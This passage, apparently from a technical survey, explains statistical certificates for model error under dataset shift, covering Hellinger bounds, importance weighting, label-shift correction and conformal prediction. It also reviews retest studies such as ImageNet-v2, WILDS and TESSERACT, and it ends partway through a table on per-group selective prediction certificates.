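For error rates, the same formula can be derived more simply. The sum in the definition of H² splits into the cases the model gets wrong and the cases it gets right. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the two parts are at most √(ε ε′) and √((1 − ε)(1 − ε′)), where ε′ is the error rate on Q. If we write ε as sin²a and 1 − ρ² as cos θ, the certificate becomes sin²(a + θ). At 5% error, a is 12.9 degrees. A permitted distance of 0.1 adds 8.1 degrees, so the certificate is sin² of 21.0 degrees, or 12.9%. The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the distribution that makes all the model's errors more common by the same factor reaches it while staying in the ball.

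*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) derives a tighter bound for recurrent networks (models that process sequences) and calls the condition on ρ a critical limitation of the Hellinger approach. That criticism seems too harsh, because the bound already equals the highest possible loss at the largest permitted ρ, so allowing a larger ρ would certify nothing more.

Weber and colleagues computed certificates for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence. Earlier methods had not scaled beyond MNIST. These were the first non-vacuous certificates at ImageNet scale, meaning that the certified error was below 100% over some range of distances. To test the certificates' validity, they drew 100,000 random changes in class proportions for each of two smaller datasets, one of small photographs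 and one of Yelp reviews. The certificates held, with a clear gap between the certified and the actual error. Weber and colleagues also compared their Hellinger bound with the Wasserstein bound of Sinha and colleagues on a small synthetic problem where both apply. The Wasserstein bound soon became vacuous as the shift grew, and it loosened as the network got larger, while the Hellinger bound hardly depended on the network. *C-RAG* (2024) later applied the same lemma to language models that look up documents before they answer.

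### Why the certified limits are so loose

In the running example, the covariate shift raises the share of type B from 10% to 50%. The Hellinger distance is √(1 − √0.45 − √0.05) = 0.325. For a source error of 4.8%, the formula gives a certified limit of 40%, while the true error after the shift is 16%.

| Shift in the running example | Hellinger distance | Certified error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
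| Covariate shift | 0.325 | 40.0% | 16.0% |
| Concept shift, inputs and labels together | 0.308 | 37.6% | 22.1% |
| Concept shift, inputs alone | 0 | 4.8% | 22.1% |

These figures use the exact source error. Using the 6.1% upper limit from 1,000 test cases instead would give a certificate of about 43% for the covariate shift.

The certified error is higher than the true error because the certificate covers every distribution in the ball. The worst distribution at distance 0.325 makes all of the model's mistakes about eight times as common without changing the mix of the remaining cases. The actual shift makes all type B cases five times as common, including the 70% that the model gets right. For the diagnostic test, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 1% gives a distance of 0.156 and a certified error of 19.6%, but the true error rate falls slightly, to 5.05%.

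The certified error can also match the true error exactly. Weber and colleagues coloured the digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red, trained a model to tell the two groups apart, then swapped the colours in part of the data. A model that relies only on colour gets every swapped digit wrong. If half the digits are swapped, the distance is 0.54, and the certified error and the true error are both 50%. A certified error of 40% is therefore worth taking seriously when a shift might target the model's weaknesses, but it is a poor forecast of the error under other shifts.

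Developers who know more about the shift can shrink the set of shifts the certificate must cover. The method in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) lets the user choose which variables may change and which relationships stay fixed, then searches for the worst subpopulation of a given size. In the running example, if only the mix of types can change, the worst error within distance 0.325 is exactly 16%. This result assumes that the model's accuracy on each type stays the same.

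### The radius nobody can measure

The concept shift figures in the table assume that the input fully determined the label before the shift, and that each type A label then flips with probability 20%. The joint distance is 0.308. If the input also determined which labels flip, the distance would be 0.424 and the certificate 54.5%, although the true error would be the same. In both cases the distance between the input distributions is zero, so a developer who estimated the radius from unlabelled inputs would certify an error of 4.8% for a model that is wrong 22.1% of the time.

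Under covariate shift, the distance between the joint distributions equals the distance between the input distributions, so one could in principle estimate the radius from unlabelled data. But Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data remains largely an open problem. Without the covariate shift assumption, measuring the radius requires labels from deployment. Anyone who has a random sample of labelled deployment data can instead apply the binomial bound to the model's errors on that sample. For a single model with a simple loss, this is easier than estimating a distance between two complicated distributions, and it gives a tighter bound.

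Recent work shows why the radius shouldn't be guessed. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that a radius chosen by rule of thumb carries no high-probability guarantee, while the radii that do carry one can depend on unknown properties of the distribution and be far too cautious. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that a robustly trained decision is not fully protected if the radius is smaller than the true shift, and performs badly from excess caution if the radius is much larger. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius from observed outcomes in a validation set and proves that, with a chosen probability, the resulting worst-case value is an upper limit on the true risk. This guarantee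 holds if the validation outcomes come from the distribution the model faces in deployment, so the method still needs current labels.

Defenders of the approach have a good reply, which is to start from the worst performance the user will tolerate and compute the smallest shift that could cause it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) do this in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*. People find it easier to say that an error rate above 10% is unacceptable than to say that the shift will stay below 0.1 on some abstract scale. The paper measures shift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under Q of log(Q/P). In the running example, the smallest shift that raises the error from 4.8% to 10% makes every error about 2.1 times as common, a divergence of 0.023. The paper compares this method with the reasoning about smoking and lung cancer, where the evidence became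 convincing partly because a hidden cause would have had to be implausibly strong to explain it away.

Stability scores are a better use of the mathematics, especially for choosing between models. Namkoong and colleagues simulated an analyst in 2015 who trained two models to predict who uses healthcare. The models had almost the same accuracy on data from that year, but their accuracy differed dramatically in later years. In the paper's tests, the designs with higher stability scores held up well under a range of shifts. But a stability score can't be used to predict how large the next shift will be. It also doesn't cover types of case missing from the source data, because any shift that introduces them has infinite divergence. Large drops in performance are hard to assess because they depend on rare, high-loss cases.

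Past shifts might indicate how large a shift a certificate should allow for. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 replications of social science experiments at 65 sites, using the results at one site to predict those at another. Prediction intervals that adjusted only for participants' observed characteristics (X), such as age, gender and education, were unreliable, so P(Y|X) had shifted too. But on a standardised scale, the shift in P(Y|X) was often no larger than the observable shift in X. Intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals.

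This is the best evidence that an observable quantity can stand in for the radius, but it comes from a favourable setting. The laboratories were all trying to run the same experiment, so the differences between them were small and accidental. Jin and colleagues caution that the pattern may fail if one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. A change in a mail provider's definition of spam would also be deliberate, and it would leave the observable shift at zero.

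### Reweighting for covariate shift

If P(Y|X) stays the same, developers don't need a worst case, because they can estimate the target risk itself. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each source case by Shimodaira's density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is the source density and q the target density. The method relies on an identity:

E_Q[loss] = E_P[w(X) × loss]

Suppose the test set in the running example has 900 cases of type A with 18 errors, and 100 of type B with 30 errors. In deployment the two types are equally common, so each A case gets weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and each B case gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted errors add up to 10 + 150 = 160 in 1,000, or 16%. This equals the true error rate in deployment, whereas the Hellinger certificate gave 40%.

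Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases now dominate it. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 360 here instead of 1,000. If type B had made up only 1% of the source, its weight would have been 50 and the effective sample size about 40.

A weighted error count doesn't follow a binomial distribution, so the binomial bound doesn't apply to it. One way to solve this is to keep every B case and discard A cases at random, keeping each with probability 0.556/5, or one in nine. About 100 cases of each type remain, and they are independent draws from the target distribution. With 32 errors in 200 cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 21%. This is a valid certificate for deployment if the weights are right and P(Y|X) has not changed.

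Real inputs don't come sorted into two types, so developers have to estimate the weights. They usually train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability η of coming from the target, the weight is η/(1 − η). For type B, η is 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 and the weight is 5, the correct value. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), weights from a classifier become erratic where source and target barely overlap, and estimating the two densities separately works badly when an input has many measurements. The paper recommends kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights so that certain weighted averages over the source match the corresponding averages over the target.

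Developers can check proposed weights without labels. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) tests them against a stream of target inputs before anyone uses them. This can expose bad weights but not a change in P(Y|X). In the flipped world every weight is 1, so the corrected error rate is still 4.8%. The replications that Jin and colleagues studied suggest that changes in P(Y|X) are common even between carefully matched sites. Their paper also cites an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

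Gaps in the source are just as dangerous. If the test set contains no type B, reweighting cannot make up for its absence. An estimate with weights rescaled to average 1 would put the error at 2%, the rate on type A, when the true figure is 16%. Unlabelled inputs can at least reveal such a gap.

### Estimating label shift from a confusion matrix

Under label shift, the weight for a case is the ratio of its class's share in the target to its share in the source. Nobody observes the target classes, but everybody can count the model's predictions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, work back from the predictions to the classes with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. If the inputs within each class look the same as before, the model confuses the classes at the same rates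 as before, and

(share of each prediction in the target) = (confusion matrix) × (weight of each class)

The matrix comes from labelled source data and the left-hand side from unlabelled target data, so solving a set of linear equations gives the weights. Epidemiologists had used a similar correction for screening tests since the 1960s.

Take the diagnostic test at its original prevalence of 10%. In the source, 9% of people are ill with an alarm, 4.5% are well with an alarm, 1% are ill without one and 85.5% are well without one. Suppose the alarm rate in deployment rises to 22%. The equations are

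0.22 = 0.09 × w_ill + 0.045 × w_well

0.78 = 0.01 × w_ill + 0.855 × w_well

The solution is w_ill = 2 and w_well = 0.889, so 20% of people are now ill. The error rate is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%. Using the alarm rate as the prevalence would have given 22%.

The method works even with an inaccurate model, provided its predictions differ enough between classes that the equations have a single solution. But a weak model makes the estimate very noisy. With 1,000 target cases, sampling error in the alarm rate gives the estimated prevalence a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for this test, compared with about 32 for a test with alarm rates of 55% among the ill and 50% among the well. Lipton and colleagues prove that the squared error of the weights grows with the inverse square of a measure of how well the model separates the classes, and shrinks in proportion to the sample sizes,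 apart from logarithmic factors.

Suppose the prevalence is still 10%, but a new batch of test kits raises the false alarm rate among well people from 5% to 14.4%. The alarm rate is again 22%, so the method solves the same equations and estimates a prevalence of 20% and an error rate of 6%, when the true error rate is 14%. A disease missing from the source data would cause similar errors, because the method has to attribute its symptoms to the known classes.

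An alarm rate of 3% is too low for label shift to explain, and the equations give a prevalence of −2.4%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, which is reasonable for sampling noise, but a clearly negative weight in a large sample means that label shift is the wrong explanation. They also suggest a broader check that reweights the source inputs by the estimated class weights and compares them with the target inputs. If the comparison uses only two possible outputs, it reveals nothing because the weights always fit. Comparing full patient records might reveal the faulty kits.

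### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s on, gives a guarantee for prediction sets rather than for an error rate. It uses scores and thresholds like those in the audit by Han and colleagues. In the common split version, the developer scores a finished model on calibration data, with lower scores for closer matches between prediction and truth. If the model predicts a number, the score could be the distance between the two. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. For a new case, the method returns every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

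If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof needs only this symmetry, so the result holds for any model, though a bad model produces larger sets.

The 90% is an average over calibration samples and over cases. If type B made up 10% of cases and type A the rest, the prediction sets could contain the right answer for 93% of type A and only 63% of type B, and the overall hit rate, or coverage, would still be 90%. If type B then grew to half of all cases, coverage would drop to 78%.

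Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repair this with importance weights. They weight each calibration case, and the new case, in proportion to its w(x). The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration cases scoring at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. If the density ratio is known and P(Y|X) is unchanged, the hit rate in deployment is at least 90%.

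They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, and created a shift by resampling cases with known weights. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals had an average hit rate of 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised the rate to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either of two classifiers. With one classifier, a random forest, the intervals were sometimes much longer. The hit rate also varied more between splits than it did without the shift, because the effective sample size was smaller. The demonstration is clean, but resampling by input leaves P(Y|X) unchanged by design, and there were only five input variables.

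Weighted conformal prediction has the advantage of failing visibly when the source data contain few cases similar to the new one. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that the threshold becomes infinite exactly when the calibration cases hold less than 90% of the total weight. Suppose type B has grown from 1% to 50% of cases, and the calibration data contain 99 cases of type A and one of type B. The A cases have a combined weight of 50, and the B case alone has a weight of 50. A new B case adds another 50, so the calibration cases hold only 100 of 150, or 67%. The threshold is then infinite, and the method returns every possible answer.

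Developers who want usable sets in such cases have to accept a trade-off. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps the largest weights. This steadies the threshold, but the weighted source no longer matches the target exactly. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that, with a suitable model of the density ratio, thresholds from estimated weights can vary less than thresholds from the true ones. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) provides a method that guarantees the hit rate for a class of covariate shifts the user specifies in advance, so the user doesn't need to know which one will occur.

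None of this helps if the labels change. In the flipped world the weights are all 1, so the sets are the same as before, and the hit rate can fall by up to 18 points. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) bounds the loss in hit rate by a Wasserstein distance between scores and splits it into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift. The method reweights to reduce the first part and trains the model's internal features to reduce the second. On six datasets it cut the gap between the promised and the actual hit rate to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also bounds the loss by a distance between scores, and uses unlabelled target data to reduce it.

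A guarantee that includes concept shift again needs a radius. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a distance with two settings, one for small changes to every case and one for the share of cases that may change completely. Small changes to every case only make the sets larger. Complete changes directly lower the hit rate, so the sets must be right for 95% of the source to guarantee 90% when up to 5% of cases may change completely. In the flipped world, 18% of labels change. A developer who knew that figure would need sets that are right for 108% of the source, which is impossible, so the only way to guarantee 90% against every shift of that size is to list both labels every time.

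## Experiments that retest finished models on new data

In theory, a model's accuracy can fall to almost any level once the data change. To find out what happens in practice, researchers have taken models with good test scores and run them on newly collected, labeled data. The experiments below date from 2018 to 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but their designs and explanations for the lost accuracy are still useful.

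### Rebuilding two famous test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, trying to keep the original procedures unchanged. For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded to the same photo-sharing site in a similar period and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the named object. For CIFAR-10, they drew on the same larger collection, and two of the researchers did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images and the new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000.

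Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Drops of this size can't be due to chance, because a test on 10,000 images measures a model's accuracy to within about one point. The exact binomial confidence interval for the best ImageNet model on the old test set was 82.5% to 83.2%. The model's accuracy was ten points below that interval on a new test set that experts had tried to make equivalent.

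An image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class, gave a clue to the cause. Recht and colleagues drew three correctly labeled test sets from one pool of candidates, changing only how they used selection frequency to choose the images.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
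| Take images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the most-selected images | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of data cleaning that few certificates would mention therefore moved accuracy by 14 points.

The old images had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment, so the matched set in the table should have been slightly easier, yet models did far worse on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the workers' votes. With only about ten votes per image, some mediocre pictures get a high score by luck. The new candidates included many mediocre pictures, while the old images had already passed a quality filter. Matching the two on noisy scores therefore let in new images that were worse than their scores suggested.

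Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per image on whether the image matched its label. The average selection frequency, meaning the share of annotators who said it did, was 85.2% for the original ImageNet images and 80.7% for the ImageNet-v2 images. After correcting for the bias caused by matching the two datasets on noisy estimates of this frequency, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) percentage points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

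This partly restores the models' reputation, since most of the drop in accuracy came from harder pictures. It is less reassuring for anyone who relies on a certificate, because a careful team tried to copy a distribution, measured the property that mattered most, and still produced a shift without noticing.

### Did repeated use wear out the old test sets?

Researchers had tuned their models on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost ten years, so the old scores might have been too high. Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy on their new test sets into three parts: the effect of tuning on the old test images, the effect of the changed distribution, and sampling error.

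Nobody can separate the first two for a single model, but a long series of models gives some evidence. If tuning had fitted the models to the particular images in the old test set, later models, which had more tuning behind them, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models also hardly changed.

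Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument, because reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount without changing the ranking or the slopes. Testing for this requires new test cases from exactly the original distribution, which two other studies had. *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that the dataset's makers had never distributed, and found some harm from reuse, but "far less severe than feared". Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, where the organisers had held back identically distributed test data. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

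Newer work adds some caution. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to the validation score in about 60% of runs in which software searched for a model's best settings, but some in the rest. It also cites theory that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes, so a two-class medical test may be more vulnerable than ImageNet, which has a thousand. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) agrees that distribution shift largely explains the drops that Recht and colleagues measured, but adds that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every compared model on the test set.

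The evidence suggests that finished models lose accuracy on new data mainly because of dataset shift, rather than because the original test set was reused. A developer who wants to certify a model still needs test cases that were not used in developing it, because reuse can have a small average effect across many models and a large effect on one of them.

### When a better test score carries over

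Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of why the ranking survived. Give each image a difficulty t and each classifier a skill s, and suppose the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If the difficulties themselves follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

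If we apply the inverse of Φ (the probit transform) to both sides, the transformed accuracy is a linear function of s. A second test set with a different μ and σ gives another linear function of s. So if we plot the transformed accuracies on the two sets against each other, all the classifiers fall on one line.

Suppose the new images are harder, and this lowers every transformed accuracy by 0.6. A classifier with 90% accuracy drops to 75%, and one with 95% drops to 85%. Their order stays the same, but the gap between them doubles from 5 points to 10. This would produce slopes above 1, like those on the rebuilt test sets, even if the better classifier had no special robustness.

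In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines across a much wider range of shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for, was above 0.99 for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets and 0.98 for satellite images from later years. Decades-old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. On CIFAR-10, longer training, more source data and different settings changed a model's accuracy on both the original and new data, but the model stayed on the line.

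This pattern helps developers, because raising a model's ordinary test score often raises its accuracy on new data too. The pattern is also more regular than the domain adaptation bound guarantees, since that bound allows accuracy on the new data to vary widely unless the two distributions are close. But the fitted line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy, so a model's accuracy on new data can be predictable and still much lower than on the original test set. Predicting it also requires fitting the line first, which takes labelled target data.

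The pattern also fails in some cases. One of the datasets consists of tissue samples from breast cancer patients at several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary random noise, R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Their theory predicts this difference, but they had no general way to tell in advance which shifts would follow a line.

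### Models that tie on the test set

Models of the same kind that are trained on the same data and get the same test score may still behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

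Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early case counts grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so they can be used to estimate that difference but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 1.2 and D = 1, so the two pairs fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 1.5% with the second. The fitting software returns one pair or the other depending on where its search starts.

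D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. Scores on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which models did better on the pixelated ones.

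This result is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found, because the two studies compared models over different ranges of accuracy. The lines cover models whose accuracies differ by tens of points. D'Amour and colleagues compared models within a fraction of a point of each other, where the test score gives almost no information about which model will do better on new data.

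Pixelation lowered the average model's accuracy by 56 points, while the choice of seed typically shifted the result by two or three. Underspecification explains why models with the same test score perform differently on new data, but most of the loss in this experiment was common to all of them. A larger network that had first trained on 300 million other images kept far more of its accuracy (86.2% on the ordinary test and 55.5% on pixelated images). When the images had very low contrast, though, its accuracy varied by 1.9 points between training runs, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

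The paper's medical example involves a more realistic shift. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their last stage of training. Their AUROC varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of those images could not readily explain the difference. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly for the new type.

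Simple linear models have this problem too. The team built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using different variants to represent groups of nearly identical ones. All did about equally well on British participants. Their results varied much more on other participants, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135.

All 50 ResNets would earn practically the same certificate on a fixed test set. So a team that retrains a certified model with a new seed and gets the same score may still deploy a model that behaves differently on unusual cases. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for the specific properties an application needs. These tests can distinguish models with the same score, but only on shifts that someone has thought of.

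### New hospitals, places and users

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with shifts that users would encounter in practice, unlike the artificial shift of pixelated photographs. Specialists in several fields helped assemble the datasets, seven of which are listed in the table.

| Task | What changes | Measure | Comparison score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
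| Find tumours in tissue samples | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Name animals in photographs | Camera location | F1, averaged over species | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| Classify land use from satellites | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Find ears of wheat | Country | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Complete program code | Code project | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |
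| Detect toxic comments | Average to worst group | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Predict review ratings | Average to 10th-percentile user | Accuracy | 71.9% | 53.8% |

(F1 combines two rates: the share of a model's alarms that are true and the share of real cases it finds. It is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either rate is low.)

Part of a model's loss on new data may arise because the new data is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some countries, and dense wheat is harder to count, so a model might do badly there even if it had trained on local pictures. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included pictures from the new countries, and tested both models on the same pictures from those countries. Because both models faced equally difficult fields, the 13.7-point gap between them is due to the missing training data. They did the same for land use. For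 the tumour data they compared results on different test sets, so that gap could include a difference in difficulty.

The comment and review figures instead compare a model's average accuracy with its accuracy on the worst-served group or on users near the bottom of the accuracy range. For the comments, that weakness already existed when the model was tested, because the source data included those groups. A certificate for the average risk could be correct and still not reveal it.

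These numbers don't show how often shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues picked datasets with large drops in performance. Their paper also lists real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one for object recognition by self-driving cars in different locations. The benchmark provides better evidence about remedies. Three training methods designed for robustness to shift mostly failed to beat ordinary training, and some did considerably worse. The exception was on the comment data, where the developers knew the groups in advance. This allowed a form of distributionally robust optimisation to concentrate on the worst-performing group and raise its accuracy from 56% to 70%.

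### Training on the past and testing on the future

The way developers split their data can also make a test set misleading. Malware authors keep releasing new variants, so a deployed detector always has to classify programs newer than the ones it was trained on. But researchers often shuffled apps from several years and split them at random, which put variants of the same malicious program in both the training and the test data.

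*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With random splits, DREBIN's F1 score was 0.91 and MaMaDroid's was 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

Part of this drop may occur because a random split also lets the detectors train on three years of apps instead of one. But it also seems to matter whether the test apps are older or newer than the training data. In another test, the detectors scored 0.76 and 0.49 on apps older than their training data, so old malware was easier for them to recognise than new malware.

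A high proportion of malware in the test data can hide a model's poor performance on newer apps. MaMaDroid's original paper reported scores of up to 0.99, in one setting with 86% malware, whereas estimates for real Android apps range from 6% to about 19%. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when the test apps were newer than the training apps, but a rule that calls every app malicious would score 0.95.

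An extended *TESSERACT* study (2024) found that detectors may not perform consistently over time, even when they are retrained on newer apps.

### Dividing a loss between inputs and labels

A model's accuracy can drop because the inputs changed or because their labels did. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces a way to estimate how much of the drop comes from each. In one example, a model that predicts who has a job was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more people whose employment is hard to predict, or similar people might have different chances of having a job there.

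The method compares the two states on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. With source density p and target density q, S has a density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The increase in risk is then the sum of three steps:

1. Move from the source inputs to S, keeping the source labels.
2. Stay on S and switch from source labels to target labels.
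3. Move from S to the target inputs, keeping the target labels.

The first and third steps measure the effect of changed inputs, and the second measures the effect of changed P(Y|X).

If both shifts in the running example happen at once, so that type B grows to half of all cases and 20% of type A labels flip, the risk rises from 4.8% to 25.6%. The shared distribution is 79% type A. Moving from the original distribution to the shared one adds 3.0 percentage points, changing the labels adds 15.2, and moving to the new distribution adds 2.6. The changed labels therefore account for about 73% of the increase.

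That percentage depends on the choice of S. Switching the labels would add 17.3 points on the source mix but only 9.6 on the target mix, because type A is rarer there. Cai and colleagues report that other reasonable shared distributions led to much the same conclusions in their experiments. Still, the exact percentage is only a rough guide to where the loss came from. The second step also needs labels from the target, as the identification theorem suggests.

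Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this division to tables of US census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). The last column below shows how well a straight line predicted target accuracy from source accuracy across 22 training methods, each run with many settings.

| Prediction task and shift | Loss of accuracy | Share due to changed P(Y\|X) | R² |
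|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

In most of the comparisons, the loss came mainly from a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the inputs. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to this change in 80% of the 169 source-target pairs that lost more than 8 points, according to their introduction, or in 87%, according to their detailed results. The last row is an artificial covariate shift that they made by resampling Californians by age. The only natural shift in which changed inputs dominated was the one over time, so the finding applies mainly to moving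 a model from one place to another.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns are the cause, and their Puerto Rico example supports this. Adding a column for how well a person speaks English reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same two places can show a large concept shift or hardly any, depending on which columns the table includes. Finding the right column requires some knowledge of Puerto Rico, as well as labels from there to check that it works. They also found that even a small labelled sample from the target helped a great deal.

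The table helps reconcile the conflicting evidence on whether accuracy on old and new data rises together. Miller and colleagues studied images, whose labels are fairly stable. In the census and traffic data, the relationship was weak when P(Y|X) had changed and fairly strong when it hadn't. But stable labels don't guarantee a strong relationship. What counts as a tumour doesn't change between hospitals, yet the tissue models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from useless to excellent at a new one.

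## Experiments that shift the data after a certificate is issued

When a model does badly on newly collected data, researchers have to work out what kind of shift was responsible. They can avoid this problem by certifying a model on one distribution and then changing the data themselves. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with selective prediction, where a model abstains unless its score for a case passes a threshold. Most of the paper deals with the earlier problem of having too few labels to get a certificate at all.

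### What a certificate costs before any shift

The certificate concerns precision, the share of answered cases that the model gets right. A target of 90% allows an error rate of up to 10%. The developer runs the model on labelled calibration data, drops the cases on which it abstains, counts the errors in the rest and computes the binomial upper limit on the error rate. The threshold passes if that limit is at most 10%.

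An average can hide a group for which the model is unsafe, so Priye and colleagues certify each group separately, such as each type of request or category of patient. They divide the permitted failure probability equally among the groups. With 50 groups and 5% overall, each test may wrongly pass an unsafe group with probability at most 0.1%, so the chance that any certificate is false is at most 5%. The model gives no answers for a group that fails its test.

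Developers also want the most lenient threshold that passes, because it lets the model answer the most cases. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best would normally invalidate the guarantee. The paper's procedure tests thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes by chance, and the test limits the probability of that to the group's share of the failure probability. As with the simpler binomial certificate, the developer must fix everything else, here the scores and the groups, before drawing the calibration data.

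A safe model can still fail the test. The table shows how many labelled, answered cases a group needs for an 80% chance of passing, with a 90% precision target and a 5% overall failure probability.

| Groups | True error rate | Cases per group | Cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
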